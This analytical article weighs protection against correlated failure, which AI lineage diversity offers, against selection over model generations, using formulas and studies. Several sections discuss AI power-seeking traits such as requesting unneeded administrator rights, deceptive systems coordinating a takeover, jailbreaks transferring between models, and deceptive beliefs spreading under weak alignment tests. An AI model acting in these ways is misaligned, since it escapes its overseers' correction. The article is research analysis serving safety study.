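# Diversity among AI lineages: protection against sudden catastrophe versus selection over model generations

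## Lineages, generations and two speeds of catastrophe

A few companies develop the most capable AI models, and many other firms build products on top of them. Diversity among AI lineages is the degree to which the models in use at any one time come from separate lines of development and behave differently as a result. The topic is part of AI safety, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing large-scale harm. It also draws on older research into how systems withstand shocks and on evolutionary biology, which lead to opposite expectations about whether diversity makes a catastrophe less likely.

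One claim is that variety among AI models protects against simultaneous failure. If every bank, hospital and power company relied on the same model, one hidden flaw could make all of them fail on the same day, but some would probably keep working if their models had different flaws. The hedging effect is this reduction in the chance of total failure.

The other claim is that variety increases competition. Where models differ, customers and investors favour some of them, developers build the next models from the favourites, and the favourites' traits become more common. The selection effect is the change in a population's average traits caused by some lineages growing faster than others. Hendrycks (2023) warns in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that this process will favour systems that seek power.

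The same policy produces both effects. A company that brings a fifth independent model to a market of four makes a single flaw less likely to reach everyone, but it also gives competition one more candidate to act on. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* puts the second point bluntly: every new AI model, however different, adds to the variation that natural selection uses.

Protection against sudden catastrophe and selection over model generations depend on somewhat different kinds of variation. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), protection depends on variation in how components that do the same job react to a disturbance. Components that react identically under the conditions that cause failure cannot stand in for one another, however much they differ in other ways. Current models may not vary enough in this respect.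 *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) carry over from one model to another. Selection requires differences that pass from a model to its successors and affect how fast the lineage grows. Two models could differ in price and manner but share every serious flaw. Competition could then still select between them, but having both would give almost no protection against sudden catastrophe.

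### Lineages, generations and the power-seeking trait

A lineage is a series of AI models in which the developer, usually a single company, builds each new model from the previous one or copies much from it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the later Claude Sonnet 4.6, can serve as an example. The developer may pass down the weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) or only the training data, methods and tests. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) defines a lineage more broadly, as all the running copies that share a heritable policy, such as those of one model family or one training recipe. A shared family name is therefore decent evidence of common descent but not proof, since a company can keep the name and change the recipe.

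A generation is one round in which models compete, some gain use or funding, and the next models inherit from them. In the Sonnet line, for example, a round would roughly consist of Anthropic releasing a model, customers adopting it or going elsewhere, and Anthropic using the income and the lessons to train a successor. The model stays fixed within a round. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* that Anthropic has committed to keeping the model underlying Sonnet 4.6 constant for its lifetime. Lo and Zhao equate a generation with one cycle of training and deployment, which they put at three months to a year, so one human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations. Companies release models at different times, so a generation of the whole market is an average over their schedules.

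A power-seeking trait is an inherited tendency of a model to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom from correction beyond what its task needs. Suppose, for illustration, that a Sonnet model processes invoices for a company and habitually asks for administrator rights it does not need, because it finishes more jobs with wide access. If Anthropic then trained the next Sonnet on records of successful jobs, the new model could inherit the habit, and if finishing more jobs won it more customers, the habit would spread. This could happen without anyone, including the model, wanting power. Hendrycks says explicitly that such behaviour can arise without intent, and Lo and Zhao's model does not assume that AI systems reason about human welfare. It can be hard to judge whether a model is seeking more than its task needs. A system that manages a data centre needs broad access, and an observer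 who sees only the request for access cannot easily tell need from excess.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Competition among models can change their average character only under certain conditions. *The Units of Selection*, by the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), lists three: individuals in a population differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of evolution by natural selection. None of these conditions requires genes, so Hendrycks can apply them to software.

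Variation, the first condition, is easy to find among AI models. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), it corresponds to differences in the mix of training data, new objectives in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and disturbances from reinforcement learning on human ratings. Hendrycks expects AI agents to differ in their goals, their beliefs about the world and their ability to plan. The selection claim requires models to vary in the trait in question. If all models sought power equally, competition among them could not make the average model more power-seeking.

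In the same simulation paper, the second condition, inheritance, occurs through fine-tuning from a saved copy of a parent model, reuse of data, and transfer of a model's architecture. Hendrycks adds imitation, which can carry a trait from one company's line to another's. He argues that even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because developers reuse the datasets, designs and training environments that worked. In his view, inheritance requires only resemblance, and rapid development would not prevent it because each model would still resemble the one just before it. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, is less sure. He suggests that once AI systems design their own successors, a successor may have little in common with its parent after even one generation. This disagreement matters because a trait that mostly fails to pass from parent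 to successor cannot accumulate, however much it helps the model that has it.

Unequal growth is the third condition. Among AI models, it means that some lines gain more users, money and computing power than others and so leave more descendants. High benchmark scores help a line grow because they attract usage and funding. At present people control this step because, as Harris notes, they decide which systems get computing resources and hence which lineages to amplify.

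Biologists distinguish this situation from evolution in the wild. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, contrast "breeder" settings, where humans control reproduction, with open "ecosystem" settings, where they do not. Much of the dispute over the selection claim depends on this distinction. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI systems under human selection succeed by being useful, and that this pressure would not induce a desire for power. *The Selfish Machine*, which criticises Hendrycks, agrees with him that superintelligent systems would pose a grave danger if they came to reproduce autonomously and without human supervision. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, think that breeding is risky too. They argue that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour in tests, which are poor at revealing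 rare catastrophic failures. This is a reason to doubt that breeders will catch a bad trait, but it does not show that the trait would help a model win customers, which the selection claim also requires.

Lewontin's conditions establish that some trait will spread, but not which one. In his 1985 restatement, reproduced in the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, he calls the three conditions necessary and sufficient and applies them to each trait separately, so any trait that satisfies all three "may be expected to evolve". Power-seeking must therefore satisfy all three before we can expect it to evolve on this basis. Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately built a simulated market of language-model agents that met all three conditions, and the traits that shifted were accuracy and the amount of text the agents produced.

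The 1970 wording also requires success itself to be heritable, which causes a difficulty when it is applied to AI companies. A rich developer with a large sales force could meet this requirement for many generations, with each model doing well because the last one did, even if no trait of the models was responsible. A power-seeking tendency might then become more or less common with the fortunes of the company whose models happened to have it. That process is weaker and less predictable than competition that rewards the tendency directly.

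### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

The hedging and selection effects matter on different timescales. The usual terms for this difference come from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). An existential risk is the potential for human extinction or for an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. The paper separates decisive risks, in which an abrupt, large-scale event does the damage, from accumulative ones, in which a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until a trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse.

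Her example of the decisive kind is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment popularised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips acquires computing resources because they help it make more. The resources make it more capable, which lets it acquire still more, and people become less able to intervene with each cycle. It removes humans because they might switch it off, or because their bodies contain usable material. Nothing in this sequence slows or reverses the process, so people have no chance to recover from the first failure.

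She illustrates the accumulative kind with a scenario set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER", named after the initials of its components: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and the infringement of rights. Fabricated media have made public argument nearly impossible, automation has eliminated close to 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices have become entry points for criminals. None of these would end civilisation by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

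Kasirzadeh's fast pathway to catastrophe starts with one superintelligence and spreads everywhere at once, while her slow pathway starts with many ordinary systems and spreads through particular clusters of institutions, with partial recoveries along the way. She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected. She cites the COVID-19 pandemic, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic supports the claim about spread better than the claim that a collapse would be permanent, because the disruption was worldwide but most economies recovered.

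Her distinction corresponds fairly well to two speeds of harm. A sudden catastrophe is irreversible, large-scale harm that happens within one generation, before competition can shift market shares much, as with the paperclip maximiser. A slow catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control that builds up over many generations, as in the 2040 scenario, where control and resilience gradually decline.

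The fit is imperfect in two ways. First, the 2040 scenario doesn't require AI models to change character from one generation to the next. Its harms could accumulate with today's models, so selection for power-seeking is one possible route to a slow catastrophe, and accumulative risk is the broader category. Second, Kasirzadeh classifies catastrophes by whether they unfold abruptly or gradually, which doesn't determine when they happen. A takeover could last a week and still come after twenty generations of competition had produced the system that carried it out. Diversity would then have had time to do harm through selection before the abrupt event it might protect against.

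### Why the unit is the generation

The hedging effect changes the odds of one event, while the selection effect builds up over model generations, so the two can be compared by the number of generations that pass before harm strikes. If harm strikes in the first generation, market shares have hardly moved and variety can do little except protect. If it strikes after twenty, a trait that gained a little in each generation may have become common. Calendar time is not a substitute, because three years hold twelve generations if each lasts three months but only three if each lasts a year. Hendrycks makes the general point that what counts is "not absolute time, but the number of generations that pass". Kasirzadeh's diagram of the two pathways has no units on its time axis because she regards the actual timing as uncertain.

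Three speeds determine where a catastrophe falls on that scale and what variety is left when it happens. The most obvious is how often developers release new models, which sets how many rounds of selection fit into a year.

Another is the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. If takeoff lasted a few months, the whole danger might fall within one or two generations at today's pace. But generations could shorten if AI systems build their own successors. Hendrycks imagines several passing within minutes, so even a fast takeoff could span many generations.

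The third speed is the rate of market concentration. As customers and money move to the most successful lineages, weaker ones disappear. Their loss removes both the protection against sudden catastrophe that diversity provided and the differences that further selection could act on.

Researchers have mostly studied the two effects separately. Those who study correlated failure examine whether AI systems fail together and take the population of systems as given, while those who study evolution examine which systems multiply and say little about shared flaws. Hendrycks comes close to connecting the two in one paragraph, where he notes that variation speeds up adaptation and also decorrelates risks, as when a farmer plants several strains of seed so that no single disease can destroy the whole field. However, he treats this resilience as an advantage for the AI population, which will "tend to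 propagate itself more" as a result. It does not necessarily protect people, since a population of AI systems that no single fault can bring down might also be harder for people to shut down.

Lo and Zhao go further by combining shared failure and selection in a single model. A crash hits all the running copies of a lineage at once, and humans prefer to restore the copies that have served them, so a lineage that behaves well some of the time can outgrow one that never does. This mixed behavior is a hedge that protects the lineage from being wiped out by a crash. But the crash strikes every AI system in the population in the same generation, so extra lineages would not make a common failure any less likely. Comparing the two effects of diversity therefore requires taking the odds of joint failure from one literature and the growth of inherited traits from the other.

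## How diversity protects against a sudden catastrophe

Having several AI lineages helps in a sudden catastrophe only if some of them keep working. How much diversity helps therefore depends on how often lineages fail together and how many must fail before serious harm occurs.

### The chance that every lineage fails

Suppose one shock, such as a new kind of cyberattack or a situation no developer thought to test, strikes N lineages at once. Each lineage fails with the same probability p. With probability ρ, the shared-failure fraction, all the lineages share the same weaknesses, so they fail or survive together. With probability 1 − ρ, each lineage has its own weaknesses and fails independently.

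All N lineages can fail in either case. If the flaw is common, they all fail with probability p, which contributes ρp to the total. If their weaknesses are separate, the chance that every one of them fails is p multiplied by itself N times, which contributes (1 − ρ)p^N. Together these give:

P(all fail) = ρp + (1 − ρ)p^N

For illustration, if p = 10%, the chance of total failure is 10% with a single lineage and 0.001% with five lineages (N = 5) that fail independently. With five lineages and ρ = 0.6, it is about 6%, because the term for separate weaknesses is close to zero but the term for the common flaw remains.

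The common-flaw term does not contain N, so adding lineages cannot bring the risk below ρp. The second lineage provides nearly all the protection that adding lineages can give. When ρ = 0.6, the chance that every lineage fails is 6.4% with two lineages, 6.04% with three, and 6% with a hundred. Making the lineages less alike reduces the risk more than adding further ones. With five lineages, halving ρ to 0.3 would halve the risk to 3%.

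The shared-failure fraction, ρ, equals the correlation between the failures of any two lineages, so researchers can estimate it from pairs. If each lineage fails with probability p, two lineages both fail with probability ρp + (1 − ρ)p². If their failures were independent, that probability would be p². The difference, ρp(1 − p), is the covariance. Dividing it by p(1 − p), the variance of a single lineage's failures, gives ρ.

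The correlation between pairs of lineages does not determine the risk that a larger group all fails, though. In the formula, each flaw is either common to every lineage or private to one, while real shocks may range more smoothly from mild to severe. If the chance of failure instead follows a beta distribution (a standard smooth curve for quantities between 0 and 1) with the same average and pairwise correlation, all five lineages fail together 3.6% of the time, compared with 6% under the formula. The 6% is close to the worst case, since five lineages cannot all fail more often than any two of them both fail.

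### Harms that need all, most or one

The conclusion can reverse if fewer failures are enough to cause the harm. The chance that at least one lineage fails is:

P(at least one fails) = ρp + (1 − ρ)(1 − (1 − p)^N)

With the same example numbers, this is about 22%, compared with 10% for a single lineage. Diversity now increases the risk, because lineages with separate weaknesses offer more chances for something to go wrong.

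| Failures needed for the harm | One lineage | Five lineages, ρ = 0.6 | Five lineages, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 10% | 6.0% | 0.001% |
| At least three of five | 10% | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| At least one | 10% | 22% | 41% |

If any one working AI system can prevent a harm, the harm happens only when every lineage fails. A malicious email gets past several AI filters only if all of them miss it, and a job applicant goes without an interview only if every employer's software rejects them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models from five companies rate how well 60 resumes fitted 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by all of them. When each firm used one of the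 models, picked at random, about 20% were. Some of these shared rejections may be legitimate, because every firm was filling the same job and a weak candidate should do badly everywhere.

When systems vote and the majority decides, harm occurs only if most of them fail. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and engineers run all the versions together and accept the majority's output. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986 with 27 programmers at two universities, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Each of 23 models wrote programs in three programming languages to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers ran the 48 programs that passed 200 acceptance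 tests on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

Voting still cut failures by about two thirds, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed. In the formula, the two averages imply a ρ of roughly one third, because independent failures this rare would almost never coincide, so nearly all of the 131 must come from common flaws. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification, which every agent worked from.

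When nobody can contain a harm afterwards, one failure is enough to cause it. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon can try one model after another until one agrees, so four safe models do not make up for an unsafe fifth. Similarly, one developer's model is enough to break into outside systems, as models from several developers did in 2026.

An attempted AI takeover is harder to classify. If well-behaved systems can detect and stop a rogue one, a takeover requires most or all systems to fail, so diversity protects people. If attack is much easier than defence, one rogue system is enough, and every extra lineage adds risk. The argument for diversity as protection therefore depends heavily on whether defenders could stop an attack, which we cannot determine from the formula.

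### Bet hedging and probability matching

Many desert plants live for one year, and some of their seeds stay dormant even when rain falls. A plant whose seeds all sprouted at once would do better in wet years but leave no descendants after a drought. The ecologist Dan Cohen modelled the trade-off mathematically in 1966, and biologists now call this way of spreading risk bet hedging.

Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo worked out the best split for a simple case in 2011, and Lo and Zhao restate it with a proof in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026). Each member of a lineage takes action A or action B. In every generation the environment favours one action for all members. Those who chose it leave m offspring and the others leave none. Suppose the environment favours A 90% of the time and a fraction f of the lineage chooses A. The lineage multiplies by mf in generations that favour A and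 by m(1 − f) in the rest.

Growth compounds, so what matters over the long run is the average of its logarithm:

log m + 0.9 log f + 0.1 log(1 − f)

The lineage typically grows fastest when f = 0.9, which splits its members in proportion to the odds. This is why the result is called probability matching. With two offspring each, a lineage that splits 90/10 typically grows by a factor of about 1.4 per generation. A lineage whose members all choose A has more offspring on average (1.8 against 1.64), but it dies out in the first generation that favours B, so its chance of lasting 20 generations is only 12%.

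The result is a reasonable argument for keeping an alternative that usually looks inferior. Even a lineage that puts only 1% of its members into B survives every shock, although it grows about 13% less per generation than it could. By analogy, a little-used AI lineage might be worth keeping in reserve, and this protection weakens as customers concentrate on the leading lineages. However, a reserve model with 1% of the market could not take over everyone's work immediately.

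The biological model's assumptions are also probably more favorable to diversity than conditions in the AI market. In the biological model, A succeeds exactly when B fails, so the two can never fail together. Two AI models could both fail in the same shock, leaving nothing to rebuild from. Whether a reserve lineage is worth its cost depends on ρ.

### How often real models fail together

Nobody has watched several AI lineages go through a catastrophe, so the evidence on ρ comes from ordinary mistakes. Kim and colleagues used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one covering 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other covering 71 models and 14,042 questions. Good models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In the 349-model collection, the average pair chose the same wrong answer 42%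 of the time, against 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the 71-model collection, the figures were 60% and 33%.

In the smaller collection, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies, after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy had a larger effect. Agreement on errors rose by more than 5 points when either model was one standard deviation more accurate than average. This weakens the protection that diversity offers, because hospitals and banks will presumably want the most accurate models, which make the most similar mistakes.

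Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They used a different measure, which corrects for accuracy and uses the probability that each model gives to each answer. They argue that this similarity undermines the use of AI models to oversee other AI models. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade others, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake itself.

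These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both have failed, whereas ρ measures whether they tend to fail on the same occasions. The closest figure to a correlation in the work of Kim and colleagues comes from the resume ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the gaps between the models' ratings and a human's had a correlation of about 0.65. That is probably too high as an estimate of ρ, because any quirk in the human's rating counts as an error shared by all the models.

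*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, from September 2026, tests whether the way models write can predict which pairs will fail together. The two researchers used a compression program to compare about 190,000 responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, since texts that compress much better together than apart have patterns in common. They then counted how often each of the 703 pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks, correcting for chance. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means the most overlap possible, the score fell from 0.167 for the most similar fifth of pairs to 0.086 for the least similar fifth.

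Differences in what the responses meant had no such effect, with a score of 0.141 at one end and 0.139 at the other. So two models can seem quite different to a reader and still make the same errors. The link between writing patterns and shared errors is modest, with a rank correlation of −0.216 after controlling for capability and meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the researchers could rule out zero on only four. Even the least similar pairs shared errors more often than expected by chance, and the researchers did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group more reliable.

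Competing companies can easily end up with the same blind spots. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies an older result by Eckhardt and Lee that the chance of two systems both failing is the product of their failure rates plus a covariance. The covariance is positive when the same situations are hard for both. In the running example, the product is 1% and the covariance is 5.4%, which add up to the 6.4% chance that two lineages both fail. Ghanem adds that different vendors usually train on overlapping public data, so their systems can share weaknesses.

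Whether more models can help depends on what causes the error. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) considers several models that might all misjudge the same case. If each model learned from its own independent data and errs with probability q, then all k models err with probability q^k, as in the formula when ρ = 0. If they learned from one common dataset, retraining from a different random start can still help with errors that come from chance in training. It does not help if the data contain no examples of some rare group of people, because none of the models then has data that distinguish that group. Only more data can make such a gap less likely.

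These tests all involve ordinary questions or theoretical cases, whereas an attacker searches for weaknesses on purpose. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, counted how many different attacks are needed to break a given share of a group of models. Breaking all five models in a group could take anywhere from one attack, if they share a weakness, to five, if their weaknesses are separate. In a small experiment with programs that recognise handwritten digits, groups with varied designs and training required more attacks than groups of near-copies.

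They then trained 20 varied digit recognisers on the labels of a single teacher model, a process known as distillation. Each one was about as easy to break as before, but it took fewer attacks to break 85% of the group. Testing each model separately would have missed this change. They report the same pattern in language models that learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Opus. Developers now use distillation widely, so the number of models on the market may overstate the number of independent defences.

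### The choice of baseline

Whether models are "too similar" depends on how similar one expects them to be. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise this objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* against the studies by Kim and colleagues (who included Garg) and by Goel and colleagues. Two students who get the easy exam questions right and miss the hard ones will agree a lot without copying. Jo and colleagues therefore reanalysed the data using a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

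Jo and colleagues also found that measured similarity depends on which models are compared. OpenAI's models seemed almost unrelated when compared only with each other, because any question they all missed was simply counted as difficult. The similarity reappeared as models from other companies that could answer some of those questions were added. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when the models being compared share the most failures. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement. A similar objection applies to the scores in the September 2026 study, which correct for tempting wrong answers but not fully for difficulty.

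Why lineages fail together matters less for the size of the hedge than for how to improve it. The formula uses how often they fail on the same occasion, and the harm is the same whether the cause is a copied flaw or a problem too hard for every system. But if they fail together because they learned from one another, adding a more independent lineage would lower ρ. If the shock is too hard for any current method, a sixth lineage built in much the same way would probably fail as well. Jo and colleagues say they cannot yet tell which explanation is right for the data they examined.

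### All aligned or all misaligned

Many AI safety researchers worry most about misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. In 2020 the researcher Evan Hubinger argued that advanced systems will probably be either all aligned or all misaligned, to about the same degree. If he is right, the formula's ρ for alignment would be close to 1.

His reasons are largely economic. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so its developer will run many copies, and most other organisations will buy or license it. Rivals that train their own will imitate the method that worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Once AI systems help build their successors, they will tend to pass on their own alignment. Less careful developers will eventually be able to afford systems as good as the first, but by then those systems will be too far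 behind the leaders to pose an existential threat.

If he is right, having several companies provides little protection, and the alignment of the first advanced system matters enormously. He also expected deceptive systems to give no warning, because their similar goals would let them easily coordinate, wait for the best moment and act together.

One of the readers who challenged Hubinger asked what the systems would have in common. This critic expected developers to use similar algorithms but fine-tune their models differently, and thought alignment would depend a great deal on the fine-tuning. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system mostly points it at a task without changing whether it is aligned. Asked whether this applied to GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, he said he meant systems that pursue goals of their own fairly coherently, and that he was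 quite uncertain. The critic also expected systems to end up similarly aligned, but because people would work to make them all safe.

Another reader suggested that a second developer might skimp on alignment if it did not affect everyday performance. Hubinger thought copying the first developer's approach would be the easiest and least risky option. The historical comparisons were mixed. One reader noted that fighter aircraft of the same period tend to look alike, but another replied that the Manhattan Project developed two types of atomic bomb at once because nobody knew which would work better.

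The longest dispute was about warnings. One reader argued that if developers use many training methods, any one of them might produce a visible failure, which should make people suspicious of the rest, and that such different systems would also find it harder to coordinate. Hubinger's main critic listed five ways a warning could arise: a system is too incompetent to hide its bad behaviour, gets caught deceiving people, takes a gamble because it is about to be replaced, or has its deception exposed by a human or by another AI. In the critic's view, similarity among systems makes exposure by another AI less likely but has basically no effect on the other four. Hubinger answered that it also makes two of the others less likely, because a coordinated deception is harder to bungle and a system has less reason to gamble if its replacement will share its goals.

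The measurements published since then do not settle this argument, because they concern wrong answers and vulnerability to attack, and two models can miss the same exam questions without having the same goals. In the example, with five lineages and ρ = 0.6, the chance that some but not all of them fail is about 16%. These cases are warnings if society can recover from a single failure, and developers may then be able to repair the remaining systems in time; otherwise they are catastrophes. If Hubinger is right and ρ is close to 1, such cases are very rare, and the risk stays at about 10% however many lineages there are.

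## How competition changes a diverse population of AI systems

When AI lineages behave differently, customers can choose between them. If customers keep favoring the same traits, the average AI system changes, and a short calculation gives the rate. The calculation applies equally to honesty, low prices and power-seeking, so it cannot be used to predict which of them will spread. That depends on whether a trait helps the systems that have it to grow, and researchers disagree about whether power-seeking does.

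### How long a trait takes to spread

Suppose that a fraction x of the AI systems in use have a certain trait, such as the habit of asking for administrator rights they do not need. The odds of the trait are x/(1 − x), the number of systems with it for every system without it. Suppose also that systems with the trait outgrow the others by the same factor in every generation. The odds then grow by that factor each time. If we write the factor as e^s, the natural logarithm of the odds, known as the logit, rises by s per generation. This s is the growth advantage. After t generations:

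logit x(t) = logit x(0) + s·t

Rearranging gives the selection time, the number of generations a trait needs to go from share x₀ to share x₁:

t* = (logit x₁ − logit x₀) / s

In the running example, a trait grows from 2% to 50%. Its odds rise from 1 to 49 to even, so the logarithm of the odds rises from −3.89 to 0. If s = 0.2, systems with the trait grow about 22% faster per generation than the rest, and the trait needs 3.89/0.2 = 19.5 generations. If s = 0.5, they grow about 65% faster, and it needs 7.8. With three-month generations, the trait takes about five years in the first case and about two in the second. Both values of s are assumptions for illustration.

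| Starting share | Generations to reach 50%, s = 0.2 | Generations to reach 50%, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.9 | 2.8 |
| 2% | 19.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.2% | 31.1 | 12.4 |
| 0.02% | 42.6 | 17.0 |

The time a trait needs to spread depends only on the logarithm of its starting share. Making the trait a hundred times rarer, from 2% to 0.02%, only about doubles that time. Each tenfold reduction adds the same delay, about 11.5 generations when the growth advantage s is 0.2. The growth advantage matters much more, because doubling s halves the time from any starting share.

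Most of the change comes late. In one generation a trait's share x rises by roughly s·x(1 − x), so with s = 0.2 a trait at 2% reaches only 2.4%, while a trait at 50% reaches 55%. After ten generations, or two and a half years in the example, a trait that began at 2% has reached only 13%. People who watched the average system over that period could easily conclude that little was changing.

The expression x(1 − x) is also the variance of the trait, which measures how much the systems differ in it. If no system has the trait, or every system does, the variance is zero and competition changes nothing, however large s is. Hendrycks makes the general point using the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that the rate of adaptation is proportional to variation.

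Adding a lineage does not raise s, but it can bring in a trait that no other system had. Once the trait is present, its exact starting share is fairly unimportant. In a market of five equal lineages, a trait found in just one of them starts at 20% and reaches half the market in about seven generations when s = 0.2. The 2% starting share in the running example therefore fits a small newcomer, or an unusual configuration that a few customers have set up, better than one of five leading models.

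The formula's weakest assumption is probably that s stays constant. Customers might tolerate a grasping system while it is rare but abandon it after hearing enough bad stories, in which case s would fall as x rose. Luck also matters when there are only a few lineages, since a trait can disappear if the only company whose models have it goes out of business.

### A simulated market of twenty agents

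Pilgrim and colleagues tested how competition affects a trait that nobody pays for. Each run of their simulated market had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task.

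Each agent began with 1,000 units of play money and earned 100 for every answer. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers replaced it in the market with a new one. They created the new agent's prompt by having Sonnet vary the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, without telling Sonnet what earned money. The agents did not know the payment rule either and had no feedback or memory, so none of them could have planned how to succeed.

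In the first of two markets, a wrong answer cost 500 units and length cost nothing, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to avoid losing money. In the second, each token (a word or piece of a word) an agent wrote cost one unit and wrong answers cost nothing, so an agent made a profit only if it used fewer than 100 tokens. The researchers ran each market ten times.

Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the first market. In the second, where only tokens had a price, it fell from 37% to 10%, and the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160. Accuracy dropped because Sonnet gets long sums right by writing out the steps. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens used and accuracy was 0.82, and agents that saved money by skipping the steps also got the answers wrong. One surviving prompt from the token market reads "You are a silent calculator", while those from the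 accuracy market instruct the agent to work step by step and check its calculations.

Rewriting can itself change traits, regardless of which agents win. To measure this, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a third condition with no money, in which they removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The change was not statistically significant over ten runs, but they could not rule out that Sonnet tends to make prompts more careful when it rewrites them. Much of the improvement in the accuracy market may therefore not be due to competition. The fall in the token market is more convincing because it went against this tendency.

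The token market also greatly reduced diversity. By the last round, the leading founder's descendants made up the entire population in 8 of 10 runs, and 93% of it on average. Since each of the 20 founders started with 5%, the selection formula gives the leader a growth advantage of roughly 0.23 per round, close to the lower value in the running example. Some of that apparent advantage is luck, because in the condition without money the leading founder's descendants still reached 32% by chance, for which the formula gives an advantage of about 0.09.

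The experiment shows that competition can change a trait that nobody rewards or punishes, if that trait is linked to one that somebody does reward or punish. It tells us little about power-seeking, because the agents could only do sums and had no resources or influence to seek. The researchers also chose two traits whose link was already well known, and the same trait rose in one market and fell in the other. Competition could spread power-seeking unnoticed if it is linked to something customers pay for, such as persistence on long tasks, but would remove it if it is linked to something they avoid. Nobody checked the answers in the token market. Pilgrim and colleagues expect bad agents to do worse where customers verify the work, but they note that customers often cannot or do not.

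### Selection by imperfect tests

Developers also choose which models to build on by testing them, and the April 2026 paper *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* models what happens when the tests are unreliable. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has one value for how well it makes the model score on an alignment test and another for how much good or harm it does in the world. A belief that scores well but does harm counts as deceptive. Models with higher scores are more likely to be parents of the next generation, regardless of the harm they do.

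If the two numbers have correlation r and follow the usual bell-shaped distribution, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is:

1/4 − arcsin(r)/2π

A quarter of all beliefs are deceptive when the test is worthless (r = 0), compared with about a tenth when it is fairly good (r = 0.8). In the simplest version of the simulation, with 50 runs per setting, selection on a worthless test left 35% of beliefs deceptive, and selection on a perfect test left none. Stronger selection made populations settle sooner but barely changed the share of deceptive beliefs, which stayed between 19% and 21%.

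A second version drew beliefs from three groups: beneficial, neutral and deceptive. The deceptive group scored as well on average as the beneficial one. When 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive group, 32% of beliefs in the final population were deceptive, and when half did, 55% were. The rise from 10% to 32% probably overstates the effect of selection, because the 10% includes only beliefs from the deceptive group, while the 32% includes every belief that scores well and does harm, including some from the neutral group.

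These versions only reshuffled the beliefs that existed at the start. When successors could also pick up new beliefs at random, as a model might during further training, test scores under the strongest selection rose from 0.70 to 0.96. The new variation let competition keep raising the scores it selected on, but the models did not become more beneficial, and their average value got slightly worse as selection grew stronger.

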